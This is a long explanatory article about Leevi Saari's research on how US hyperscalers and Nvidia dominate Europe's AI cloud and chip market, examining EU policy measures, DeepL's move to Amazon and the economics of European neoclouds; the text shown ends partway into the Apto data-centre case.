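# Leevi Saari on cloud, chips and market concentration in European AI

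## Saari's work and the market he describes

Leevi Saari is a PhD candidate at the University of Amsterdam who studies the political economy of artificial intelligence in Europe: who pays for AI, who owns the machines it runs on, and what leverage this gives them over companies and governments. He is also EU Policy Fellow at the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the power of large technology companies. His main claim is that a few US firms, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, have so much control over the AI market that Europe's attempts to reduce its dependence on them can increase it.

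He came to the subject through legislation. As a policy adviser in the European Parliament, according to the profile page AI Now Institute's *Leevi Saari*, he worked on the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the AI Act, and advised a vice-chair of the Parliament's special committee on AI. He has also held research posts at the universities of Helsinki, Tampere and Oxford, as a second profile, FEPS's *Leevi SAARI*, records. (FEPS is the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a Brussels think tank.)

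### His writings since 2024

Saari wrote most of his texts on the AI market with co-authors. The first large one, *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy*, is the lead chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays on industrial policy, meaning the use of public money, purchasing and rules to build up chosen industries. He wrote it with Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises governments and funders on AI industrial policy, and with Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now. On 15 October 2024, the day the collection came out, a Finnish foundation published a short essay by Saari alone, *Tekoälyhaaveista tekoälyrealismiin* (2024), roughly "from AI dreams to AI realism". In it he warned, half a year before the first of the EU plans he later criticised, that an ill-considered rush into AI could increase Europe's dependencies.

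On 14 November 2024, Saari and Kaltheuner started a newsletter, the *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, which tracks EU spending and company news. In February 2025, Saari wrote about the politics behind the spending with Daniel Mügge, a professor at the University of Amsterdam. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, Mügge and Saari (2025) asked whether Europe was giving in to the Trump administration or adapting its rules to help its own firms. The EU had adopted its AI Act only eleven months earlier and had boasted of its power to regulate. Since then, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had shelved a directive on who is liable when AI harms people, and was promising that its codes of practice would help AI companies more than restrain them.

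Mügge and Saari argued that three forces were pulling on EU policy at once. One camp wanted deregulation and deeper markets to make the EU more competitive. Another wanted digital sovereignty and was ready to use the state to get it, for instance through "buy European" clauses in public purchasing. The third force was inertia, which weakened both camps because the member states had designed the EU's institutions without a strong executive. Mügge and Saari declined to pick a winner. By June 2026 the sovereignty camp had gained ground without displacing the other. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) observed in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* that a programme first framed as competitiveness had acquired measures in the name of sovereignty.

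Saari's research on investors led to a single-author article in the journal *Competition & Change* (2026) about who finances European AI start-ups. Its key phrase, "inversion of conditionality", refers to investors setting terms for the state. Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future took up the phrase in Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026). *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, which Saari wrote with Boxi Wu for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, appeared in May 2026. It examines 19 alternative suppliers of AI computing and is the most detailed study of the market itself. Saari's series with Kaltheuner in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, which began in June 2026, is the most recent of these works and the most direct in its criticism of the Commission.

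The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, FEPS and the Finnish foundation are all close to social democratic parties, and AI Now has long been critical of Big Tech. Saari therefore writes largely for publishers that already distrust the firms he describes. This is a reason to check the source of each of his figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The AI stack

An AI product depends on several layers of equipment and services, which people in the industry call the AI stack. Chips are the bottom layer. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle varied tasks a few at a time, whereas AI needs chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia dominates their supply. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells a rival line. Europe's one strong position in this layer is the Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography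 machines that every producer of leading-edge chips needs. Kaltheuner and colleagues call ASML almost the only European lever in the material side of AI.

The chips sit in data centres, warehouses with heavy power supply and cooling. The hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), build many of these. Telecoms operators run some, and colocation companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty build others and lease out the space. Saari and Wu cite a 2023 estimate that hyperscalers have contracted around 70–75% of colocation capacity, so counting only the buildings they own would understate their share.

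One layer up, cloud companies rent out the machines over the internet. A customer can rent bare computing power and install whatever it likes, rent a ready environment for developing software, or use finished software that runs on the provider's machines. The three hyperscalers sell all of these. They compete with smaller European firms such as OVHcloud, Hetzner and IONOS and, since the AI boom, with neoclouds. Neoclouds are private companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that were founded or rebuilt to rent out AI chips.

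The next layer is the models, the trained systems that produce text, images or code. Some are proprietary, so only the maker and its chosen partners can run them. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the leading examples. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the leading model makers are American or Chinese, and France's Mistral is the best-known European one. In *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) point out that the American makers also have close ties to the layer below, with OpenAI tied to Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic to Google and Amazon.

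Applications, the products people use, are the top layer, and Europe has many companies that make them. The Commission counts over 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, with a combined value of €161 billion. Kaltheuner and Saari object that this count is based on where companies have their headquarters, which doesn't show where the money ends up. Their main example is Lovable, a Stockholm company whose users build apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends its users' requests to models made by Anthropic and Google.

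In *Political Economy of the Private AI*, his slides for a talk in Vienna in March 2026, Saari drew the stack slightly differently, with distribution at the top and capital and energy alongside the layers. Distribution means the channels through which business customers find and buy AI, and much of it consists of catalogues that the three hyperscalers run inside their own clouds. It matters a good deal to his argument because a European firm could in principle build a good model and rent good machines and still have to sell through Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

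### Training, inference and two kinds of cloud

Companies use AI chips for training and inference. To train a model, engineers connect thousands of chips in one place and run them together, often for weeks, to adjust the model to a vast amount of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Requests arrive at all hours and users expect immediate replies, so inference needs capacity that is always available and spread across locations near users. It also needs powerful chips, though not necessarily the newest.

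Saari expects most future demand for AI processing capacity, and most of the revenue, to come from inference (running trained models). EU programmes have concentrated on training, largely because Europe already had public supercomputers to build on. Saari and Wu call it "handover blindness" when policymakers pay for a model's training but overlook whose machines it will run on afterwards.

Both jobs belong to what they call the AI cloud, which they distinguish from the conventional cloud that stores files, hosts websites and runs ordinary business software. The physical differences are large. The table combines figures from Saari and Wu with some from Saari's Vienna slides.

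| | Conventional cloud | AI cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | CPUs | GPUs and other AI chips |
| Cooling | Air | Liquid |
| Power per rack | 5–10 or 12–15 kW | 100–150 kW, with 600 kW expected |
| Power per site | About 10–50 MW | Up to 1,000 MW |
| Cost of building | About $10 million per MW | About $50 million per MW |
| Best location | Near internet exchanges | Where land and power are cheap |
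| Hardware loses its value over | 5–10 years | 2–6 years |

A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. Saari and Wu give two ranges for the power a conventional rack draws, 12–15 kW in their text and 5–10 kW in their summary table, and do not explain the difference. On either range, an AI rack draws between seven and thirty times as much. Air cannot remove that much heat, so an operator moving into AI usually cannot just put new chips into an old data hall.

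The costs differ even more than the engineering. On these figures, a conventional 50 MW site costs about half a billion dollars and a 1,000 MW AI site about 50 billion. The owner of the AI site also has less time to earn the money back. An owner has to recover a tenth of the hardware's price each year if it keeps its value for ten years, but half if it keeps its value for only two. The ranges for the two kinds of site overlap at five to six years, and how fast AI chips age is disputed. Sellers of computing time say that older chips stay useful for less demanding work. If they are right, the AI cloud is still expensive to enter but much less punishing for small firms.

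### How concentrated the market is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took around two-thirds of the world's cloud spending in 2023, up from 47% in 2016, according to figures Saari and Wu use from the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body. For Europe, they give US hyperscalers 70% and European companies 15%, which leaves about 15% for everybody else. (They describe these as shares of the cloud companies in Europe, but they must mean market share, since three firms cannot be 70% of the companies.) EUISS, the EU's own institute for security studies, puts the three firms' share of Europe's cloud market in 2025 at more than two-thirds. These figures cover different territories and come from different counts, so they don't establish a trend for Europe, but the American share is roughly the same in all of them.

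None of them measures the AI cloud. Saari and Wu say that no systematic data exist on its size, geography or suppliers, so it has to be examined case by case. They cite data on data-centre construction in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from the first half of 2024, in which the largest hyperscalers account for most of the new building, but those data also mix AI with conventional cloud.

Saari infers from cases and from the conventional cloud market that US hyperscalers dominate AI computing in Europe. He is probably right. Their true share could be lower than 70%, because neoclouds sell AI computing but barely exist in the conventional market. It could also be higher, because the leading proprietary models reach customers mainly through the three hyperscalers' clouds, a point central to the argument of *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026).

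### Why more European companies need not mean more competition

The 2024 lead chapter, which Saari wrote with Kaltheuner and others, describes large-scale AI as concentrated both horizontally and vertically, with a few firms dominating a given layer and the same firms strong in several layers. Newcomers need compute, data, capital, skilled people and a way to reach customers, and the incumbents help supply all of these. Saari and his co-authors therefore think Europe cannot fix concentration just by founding more companies. This reasoning is necessary to Saari's larger claim, which market shares alone would not support.

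Start-ups therefore make deals with the large technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave these companies access to their models in return for money and compute. The incumbents in effect acquired Adept, Character.ai and Inflection, which might have become competitors, through agreements that sidestepped merger rules. The incumbents also influence firms they have no deal with, because a sensible founder avoids markets that Google or Microsoft is likely to enter and builds something that complements their products.

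The chapter's overall picture of the market draws on the economist Cecilia Rikap, who describes an "entrenched and established core of Big Tech surrounded by a turbulent periphery". Companies in the periphery can compete fiercely without hurting the core, because every start-up that grows buys more from the core. On this view, a thriving European start-up scene would reinforce the concentration it was supposed to break.

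The chapter's European evidence, drawn from a sample of prominent AI companies, is more mixed than the theory. Some companies managed their dependence by combining public and private computing, spreading their work over several clouds, or renting from neoclouds. Kaltheuner and colleagues argue that this variety disappears as companies grow, because selling worldwide requires the hyperscalers' machines and sales channels. They cite Mistral's partnership with Microsoft and Finland's Silo AI, which offered its models on Google Cloud.

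Two examples are limited evidence for a claim about what happens to companies as they grow. The finding that most of the computing clusters behind the sample used Nvidia chips is better supported, but its data is also incomplete. AI Now Institute's *Methodology for EU AI Startup Market Analysis* acknowledges that, for several providers, the researchers did not know how much of a cluster each type of chip made up, and that some companies may have had suppliers the researchers did not identify. They assumed that any missing suppliers used the same hardware.

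The claim that additional European companies do not by themselves weaken the hyperscalers is better supported than the claim that they strengthen them. The cases support the first claim well enough, since a new translation service or app builder competes with others of its kind and puts no pressure on the company that rents it machines. The second claim depends on the new firms spending mostly on the core and being unable to move that spending easily, which the 2024 chapter asserts more than it shows. By June 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari were putting the point more carefully, writing that more start-ups "will not necessarily lead to more independence".

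### The EU measures in question

Saari criticises four EU measures that try to raise either the supply of computing or the demand for AI. The Commission published the general programme, the AI Continent Action Plan, in April 2025, and one of its goals is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2033. AI gigafactories are very large computing sites with public support. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* reports the Commission's estimate that each will need at least €4–5 billion. The Apply AI Strategy is meant to get European companies and public bodies to use more AI. The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a proposed law to expand data-centre capacity and steer some public demand to European providers. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026 in a wider package on technological sovereignty, which the London defence think tank RUSI discusses in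 *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*.

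## Why models made in Europe end up on American clouds

Saari and Wu use the term "handover blindness" in discussing a sequence that begins when a company trains its model on a European public supercomputer. The company then puts the model on a US cloud, and the European businesses that use the model pay the cloud's owner from then on.

### The path of one model

Saari and Wu name two public supercomputers, Leonardo in Italy and LUMI in Finland, but no model that went through such a handover. Mistral 7B, the first open-weight model from France's Mistral AI, comes close. In *Announcing Mistral 7B*, Mistral AI thanks the operators of Leonardo, which is part of the EU's supercomputing programme EuroHPC, "for their resources and help". The company released the model on 27 September 2023, and twenty days later Camus and Le Moullec (2023) announced in *Vertex AI adds Mistral AI model for powerful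 and flexible AI solutions* that Google was building it into Vertex AI, the service through which Google's cloud customers use AI models.

The fit is loose, though. Mistral also thanks the American neocloud CoreWeave for round-the-clock help with its cluster, and the acknowledgements don't divide the training between the two. Nor did anyone have to go to Google. Mistral gave the model an open licence, and the accompanying paper, *Mistral 7B*, describes ways to run it on one's own machines as well as on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. (It is history by now. The online model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B*, gives 30 March 2025 as its retirement date.)

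Users of an open-weight model, then, choose whether to run it on an American cloud. Mistral AI reports in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Many may rent those cloud environments from a hyperscaler, but Mistral gives no figure. Saari and his co-authors need an argument about the market to show that European models generally end up on American clouds.

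### Revenue from running models

That argument assumes that the lasting demand for AI computing, and most of the revenue, comes from inference. One reason Saari and Wu give is that training will matter less "as model capabilities saturate". But models improved quickly in 2026, and customers paid far more for the best of them. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $44 billion by the following spring. Its gross margin on inference, the share of that revenue left after the cost of running the models, also rose from a starting point below 40%.

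The premise holds even if model capabilities don't level off. If anything, the revenue figures strengthen it, since Anthropic earns its money when people use its models. But Saari and Wu also conclude that public spending on training machines may prove partly misallocated, and that conclusion has become harder to defend. When capabilities keep rising, a model maker has to train repeatedly to keep its place. The EU programmes that supply training machines therefore solve half of a real problem for European makers that lack them.

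### Models that come with a cloud

The argument also holds only if most of the demand is for proprietary models, which European clouds cannot host without the maker's consent. Kaltheuner and Saari describe the bargain that ties the leading proprietary models to American clouds, in which the cloud company provides cheaper computing in return for a promise of future spending or a stake in the model maker.

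A customer can therefore buy from a European seller and still end up on an American cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari's example is OpenAI for Germany, a service that the German software company SAP calls sovereign and that runs on Microsoft's Azure. T-Systems, the IT arm of Deutsche Telekom, runs open-weight models such as Qwen 3 Coder on its own cloud in Germany, but uses Azure machines in Sweden for OpenAI's GPT 5.2.

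Counting only three clouds is a slight simplification. By December 2026 DigitalOcean, a smaller American cloud, also offered GPT-5 models and Claude, though it distinguishes the models it hosts from "third-party commercial models", so it may only be passing requests along. OpenAI also gets computing from CoreWeave. These exceptions reduce dependence on three particular companies, but they do little to reduce Europe's dependence on American clouds, because DigitalOcean and CoreWeave are American too.

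Kaltheuner and Saari don't say how much of Europe's demand is for proprietary models. Customers could switch to open-weight models, and the best of these, made in China, are not far behind the proprietary ones. In her own essay, *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Kaltheuner (2026) cites the research organisation Epoch AI, which puts the average gap at three to four months, down from as much as one to two years in 2023–24. She also says that GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, matches or comes within a few points of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on many benchmarks.

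The International Center for Law & Economics argues, however, that the gap in economic value between the best models' output and merely good output widened substantially over the year to spring 2026. Both can be right, because a four-month lead is worth more if models improve faster. A company that translates manuals may not care about the difference, but one that has AI write its software may pay a good deal for it. So open-weight models let many European customers avoid the hyperscalers, provided they can rent the models from someone else.

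### Chips before customers

Kaltheuner and Saari doubt that European clouds can compete in serving open-weight models, at least the largest ones. To serve one, a provider has to set aside expensive chips for that model alone, whether or not requests come in. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own such chips, bought for proprietary models and a large existing customer base, and can use idle ones for their own business. A European provider has to buy the chips first and pay for them while it waits for customers. Meanwhile, customers choose clouds that already offer good models. European clouds have responded by offering small and medium-sized models that need fewer chips. Hetzner offers only servers with GPUs, not ready-to-use models.

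Kaltheuner and Saari supported this in June 2026 with the catalogues of two providers, and warned that such catalogues change quickly. They did.

| Provider | As Kaltheuner and Saari described it on 29 June 2026 | What the providers' own pages show |
|---|---|---|
| IONOS (Germany) | Largest model is Llama 3.1 405B, last a leader in mid-2024 | Llama 3.1 405B ends on 15 September 2026, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as its replacement |
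| Scaleway (France) | Best model was near the frontier in late 2025 | GLM-5.2 since 26 June 2026, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash |

On Scaleway, they were three days out of date. Scaleway (2026) announced GLM-5.2 on 26 June, ten days after Z.ai presented it, and Scaleway's *Generative APIs supported models* now lists it alongside a DeepSeek model. The reseller EUrouter also lists the newer GLM 5.3 among Scaleway's models. The replacement IONOS chose affects cost as well as quality. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every fragment of text, while the Qwen model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion. The Qwen model still needs a lot of memory, but each answer takes much less computing.

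European clouds now offer current open-weight models, but a catalogue doesn't show how many customers a provider can serve. Scaleway limits how fast customers can send requests to its shared models, and neither company's list gives the number of chips behind a model. It is plausible that European clouds can't yet offer these models in the volumes Amazon can, or in as many parts of the world.

Mistral AI is trying to get customers to commit before it builds. In August 2026 it announced that it would pool multi-year commitments from large companies to support new computing capacity in Europe, and it plans to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030. It will also run other makers' open models on its machines, starting with GLM-5.2. If enough companies sign, the chicken-and-egg problem has more to do with organisation than with a fixed feature of the market.

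### Three ways to deepen dependence

Kaltheuner and Saari conclude from these premises that European policy can end up helping the companies it wants to depend on less, in three ways. Europe can promote the use of AI, which raises demand for proprietary models and the clouds that come with them. It can build gigafactories, but the models made there then run on hyperscalers' machines. Or it can build inference capacity that only the leading US AI companies have enough demand to fill. Saari and Wu suspect that Apto's data centre near Milan, which has indirect public backing, will end up serving those companies.

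Lovable, the Stockholm app builder, is Kaltheuner and Saari's main example of what happens when AI use grows. Because it relies on models from Anthropic and Google, each new customer it wins in Europe is also a new customer for those two companies. On 4 June 2026 Lovable announced a larger partnership with Google Cloud, which it expected to increase its use of that cloud fivefold. The deal gives it wider access to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Google has invested in Anthropic, and its investment arm CapitalG led Lovable's latest funding round, so Google stands to gain whichever of the two models Lovable picks. Kaltheuner and Saari write that the cost of models and cloud services takes a substantial share of such companies' revenue, but they give no figure for Lovable.

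Lovable pays for the models, the model makers spend part of that income on training better ones, and the better models attract more users to Lovable and its competitors, which brings the model makers more income. The clouds earn money from both the training and the use. Kaltheuner and Saari say that data from use also feeds this loop, but this is less certain, because providers often promise business customers not to train on their data, as DeepL does for its paying customers. A supplier can still learn which products sell. In April 2026, images on the social network X appeared to show that Anthropic had built an app builder into Claude, in direct competition with Lovable.

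The three routes differ in how much they damage Europe's independence. Promoting AI use deepens dependence if the new use is of American models, as much of it probably is at present. Moving models trained in the gigafactories to American clouds limits what Europe gains from training them, but it needn't leave Europe worse off. If a European company running Claude on Amazon's cloud switches to a French model there, it depends less on an American model maker and just as much on Amazon. The move to American clouds may not be necessary, since Saari and Wu mention that policymakers are still discussing how far the gigafactories could be used for inference. The third route's effect depends largely on whether Mistral or anyone else can gather enough European demand to use the machines' full capacity.

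### DeepL's move to Amazon

The German translation company DeepL trains its own models at a data centre in Sweden, and for years it processed paying customers' texts only on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. It needed neither an American model nor a public supercomputer. In April 2026 it told customers it would also start using Amazon Web Services.

Herbig reports in *DeepL*, an article for the German technology site Heise, that from 20 May DeepL would by default process texts in Amazon's data centres around the world, including in the EU, the US and Japan. Only customers with special contracts could choose a fixed region. Anyone who objected could keep their subscription until the end of the billing period, but no later than 31 December 2026.

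DeepL gave several reasons for using Amazon's cloud. It wanted fast responses everywhere, above all for live voice translation, and capacity that could grow as demand peaked in different time zones. Some countries require companies to keep data within their borders, and Amazon's network makes this easier. DeepL also mentioned that Amazon's customers could now buy its service through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's catalogue of business software.

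Kaltheuner and Saari also infer two motives. DeepL was planning to go public that year, and investors would probably have resisted heavy borrowing for new data centres. It also had to compete with Google Translate, which is everywhere, so Amazon's sales channel "likely drove the decision". The dates are consistent with these motives but don't prove them. *DeepL launches on AWS Marketplace* (Milburn, 2026) reported the listing on 26 February, before existing customers heard about the change, and DeepL had been writing the new terms into contracts since the start of the year.

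People in the industry interviewed for *'Europe is a digital colony'* (Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders, 2026) disagree about what DeepL's move means. Benjamin Erhardt, a Munich investor, took it as proof of how competitive Amazon's offer is. Richard Van Anholt, whose Dutch start-up runs AI applications on European machines, said OVH and Hetzner have enough scale, but a company like DeepL would need more developers and more money to work with them. Cristina Caffara, who chairs the EuroStack initiative for European digital infrastructure, said DeepL was out of step with companies across Europe, which were moving the other way. She has a stake in that being true, and the article gives no figures to support it.

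Kaltheuner and Saari write that no European provider could have given DeepL what it needed, but they emphasise Amazon's control of distribution and resist the conclusion that it simply has the better product. DeepL's own reasons for choosing Amazon support both explanations, since a worldwide network is part of a good product and the Marketplace is a sales channel. The difference matters for policy because a European cloud could in time open data centres on other continents, but better machines would not bring it the business customers who already buy their software through Amazon.

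### Access to the best models

Other critics of EU policy worry more about Europe losing access to American models altogether than about who earns the money. *Europe 2031*, a fictional story by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues published in June 2026, describes a Europe that neglects AI until it can no longer shape its own future, and that loses access to the best American models in 2029. Within days of publication, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its advanced models. The order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

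The scenario's best-known recommendation is that 15% of the world's AI computing should be in Europe by 2031. Maximilian Negele, a co-author, defended it against Kaltheuner in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate moderated by Jahangir (2026). For Negele, sovereignty means that nobody else can suddenly take away what you rely on, and in AI this comes from mutual dependence. He argues that European companies are not building enough computing because they lack a business model for it, so Europe should let American companies build there too. If Washington then restricted access to models, Europe could bargain by threatening to shut down the machines on its soil. Negele thinks computing would stay important even if models became interchangeable, because it would still limit how much anyone could run them. He wants private capital to pay for the new computing, including American capital that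 would otherwise go elsewhere.

Kaltheuner speaks only for herself in her reply, not for Saari. She calculates that 15% would mean 55 gigawatts, compared with about 2 today, and around 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. Because chips are scarce and power is cheaper elsewhere, she argues, American companies would want tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity before they came. Europe would then mostly be running US models on US clouds. She also doesn't trust security guarantees from Washington to keep those machines available, and points out that in the scenario itself the US rations computing in 2029 and halves Europe's share. Her more basic objection is that the plan makes sense only if the best models keep a large, lasting lead that is worth its price.

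On that last point, the evidence from 2026 favors Negele, given how much customers now pay for the best models. But the June order exposes a weakness in his remedy. The US government restricted the models themselves, so more chips in Frankfurt or Paris wouldn't have helped. Machines in Europe protect Europeans from such an order only if they can run a model that Washington can't withdraw, which for now means an open-weight one. They give Europe bargaining power only if American companies need them for more than serving Europeans, because otherwise shutting them down would mainly hurt Europe.

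Open-weight models also carry a risk. Negele noted in the debate that China had begun to restrict access to some of its open models. Kaltheuner answers that nobody can recall weights once they are public. That is true, but if China stopped releasing new models, Europeans would be left with increasingly outdated ones and would have to train the next ones themselves.

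## Why Europe's alternative cloud firms depend on Nvidia and the hyperscalers

A European company that wants to run an open-weight model without using Amazon, Microsoft or Google has to rent AI chips from another provider. Saari and Wu looked at 19 companies that rent out such chips, or plan to, in the European Economic Area. Thirteen are neoclouds, ranging from CoreWeave, the largest in the world, to small firms such as Nebul in the Netherlands. The other six are conventional clouds that have added AI chips, including OVHcloud and Hetzner.

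Saari and Wu collected their data from public sources in November 2025. For each company they recorded, where they could, its revenue, data centres, chips, products, known customers and dealings with governments. They picked companies that had a large market share, had made recent announcements or came up often in EU policy debates, then checked the list with experts. They rightly call the research exploratory, because the sample is nineteen prominent companies. It can show how firms in this business try to make money, but its percentages can't be applied to the European market as a whole.

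### Four strategies and a small market

Few of the 19 companies compete directly with the hyperscalers. Saari and Wu distinguish four strategies, which companies often combine. The most common is specialisation, which usually means selling to customers that want to keep their computing out of American control. Sesterce, a company from Marseille, has announced a €52 billion plan to build 1.5 gigawatts of "sovereign" computing for such customers. Another strategy is upgrading, which means selling more than bare machines. Scaleway, for example, offers AI services on top of its chips.

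Consolidation here means joining with a large partner or buyer. For example, Nokia and the Norwegian investor Aker put money into the London company Nscale, which is building a site in Norway for OpenAI. In their summary, Saari and Wu instead use the word to mean small providers combining to reach a larger scale. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match chip owners with people who want to rent chips.

Specialisation is difficult because many companies are after the same customers. The data-centre company Equinix expects the market for AI computing from suppliers other than the hyperscalers to reach €12 billion by 2030. Even over ten years, Sesterce would need more than 40% of that market every year to earn back its €52 billion, not counting electricity or interest. Equinix's estimate may be low, or may cover only Europe, since CoreWeave alone already has revenue of $5.25 billion. But the EU's own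 AI factories and gigafactories will also offer computing to much the same customers.

### The cost of an idle chip

Hyperscalers can pay for most of their chips from the profits of their other businesses, but neoclouds usually have to borrow, with the chips themselves as security. Chips are poor security because they lose value quickly, and neoclouds often pay high interest. They have to repay the loans while the chips still earn good money, which is possible only if customers use the chips nearly all the time.

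A neocloud can't count on steady revenue from customers who come and go. It needs a take-or-pay contract, in which the customer pays for a fixed amount of capacity for years, used or not. Saari and Wu argue that hyperscalers are among the few companies able to sign contracts on that scale. Renting chips to the hyperscalers can therefore be the safest plan for a neocloud that set out to compete with them.

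Their illustration is a $40,000 chip that becomes obsolete after two years. Its owner, they write, has to rent it out almost around the clock just to break even. The table shows how much rent per hour the owner would need to recover the price of the chip alone, before paying for electricity, interest, buildings or staff. (The arithmetic here and below is the writer's, not Saari and Wu's.)

| Working life of the chip | Rented all the time | Rented half the time |
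|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $2.28 | $4.57 |
| 5 years | $0.91 | $1.83 |

Saari and Wu also cite Uptime Institute figures for renting a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips on demand, which cost an average of $34 an hour from a neocloud and $98 from a hyperscaler. The neocloud price is about $4.25 an hour per chip. At that rate, a chip with a two-year life earns back its purchase price if customers rent it 54% of the time. Other costs raise that percentage, and customers who sign for years usually pay less. At $2.50 an hour, the owner would have to rent the chip out 91% of the time to earn back its purchase price.

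The result depends even more on how long the chip lasts. If sellers are right that older chips stay useful, a claim Saari and Wu mention in a footnote, the cost falls to $0.91 an hour over five years of constant use, though rents will also fall as better chips arrive. Two years is the low end of Saari and Wu's range of two to six. They cite a forecast by the asset manager Brookfield that operators will phase out the H100 by 2028. Nvidia began shipping that chip in 2022, which suggests a working life of five or six years.

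The two-year chip is closer to a lender's worst case than to a typical one, but lenders set interest rates with the worst case in mind. The pressure is lower for the conventional clouds in the sample, because OVHcloud and Hetzner can cover a bad year in AI with income from ordinary cloud services, as the hyperscalers can on a larger scale.

### Who rents the chips

The best evidence that neoclouds depend on very large customers comes from CoreWeave. Between 62% and 77% of its revenue came from Microsoft and computing for OpenAI, according to figures that Saari and Wu take from Ed Zitron, a commentator and persistent critic of the AI boom. Zitron also calculated that without Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, the combined revenue of CoreWeave, Nebius and a third neocloud, Lambda, would be about $1 billion.

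These figures show dependence on a handful of American buyers, not all of them hyperscalers, and provide little evidence about the smaller European firms. Saari notes in his Vienna slides that data on customers are highly confidential, and he bases his point about revenue on US providers. Nscale's site for OpenAI in Norway fits the pattern, but for most of the European companies in the sample, dependence on hyperscalers as customers is an inference from how the business works.

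Data-centre owners also favour the hyperscalers. Using figures from the research firm datacenterHawk, Saari and Wu estimate that hyperscalers in the EU pay about 25% less for space than wholesale customers and about 50% less than retail ones. This adds to a neocloud's costs, but it isn't a sign of anything improper, since large buyers get discounts in most trades.

Yet the neoclouds charge about a third of what the hyperscalers do for a similar machine. Saari and Wu explain that start-ups stay with the hyperscalers despite the higher price because they get free credits, their engineers already know the platforms, and the models they want are available there. Saari made a similar point at an expert roundtable on the gigafactories. He warned in *The AI Gigafactory* that engineers at European start-ups are more likely to care about efficiency and ease of use than about sovereignty.

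### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

About 78% of the 19 companies, or roughly 15 of them, have what Saari and Wu call strategic partnerships with Nvidia. The partnerships give the companies preferential access to chips, and in some cases Nvidia has also bought shares in them. Partnership alone doesn't show that a company couldn't manage without Nvidia's help, since Nvidia has 385 partners in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and a company that rents out Nvidia chips has good reason to become one.

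CoreWeave is an extreme case of dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia invested in the company, which bought Nvidia chips and then used them as security for loans to buy more. Nvidia has also agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Because Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier, part-owner and customer of last resort, trouble at Nvidia would hurt CoreWeave in all three relationships.

Nvidia's interests also conflict with those of the neoclouds. Nvidia releases a new product every 12 to 18 months to keep its sales growing, and each one lowers the value of the chips that neoclouds are still paying off. In his slides, Saari compares Nvidia to a car salesman who wants a taxi driver to buy a new car every year because the old one uses too much fuel, while the driver would rather keep the car for ten years.

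Because Google and Amazon have their own chips, Nvidia wants customers other than the hyperscalers. This gives it a reason to help neoclouds stay in business, at least while it worries about losing its largest buyers. The hyperscalers' chips also mean that a neocloud may escape Nvidia only by moving closer to a hyperscaler. Google has promised to take computing capacity from the neocloud Fluidstack, and Saari and Wu believe it did so to persuade Fluidstack to use Google's chips.

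In May 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where customers can rent chips from many providers through a single interface. Lepton gives small providers access to large customers they might not reach alone. But those customers deal with Nvidia, and if the providers' chips all look alike to them, the providers can compete on little except price. Saari and Wu call this a "commodity trap" because the providers then earn too little to pay off their chips, let alone develop better services. This is a prediction based on incentives, since Saari and Wu give no figures for Lepton's sales or the providers' margins.

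They write that it is only a slight exaggeration to say Europe's pursuit of AI sovereignty is moving its dependence from American clouds to Nvidia. That is fair for a customer that leaves Google's own chips for a neocloud that uses Nvidia's. But a customer that rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft already depends on both companies. Moving to a European neocloud is some progress for that customer, because it ends the dependence on Microsoft, though not on Nvidia.

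### The Apto case

Saari and Wu's main example of how these incentives can affect public policy is a data centre near Milan. On 12 May 2025 the European Investment Fund (EIF), part of the EU's public bank, and the Italian development bank CDP announced a €200 million investment in a data-centre fund run by the asset manager PIMCO, a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz. According to EIF (2025), €150 million came from the EIF and €50 million from CDP's investment arm, and the EU's InvestEU programme guaranteed €86 million of the total. The EIF presented the investment as support for digitalisation and data sovereignty.

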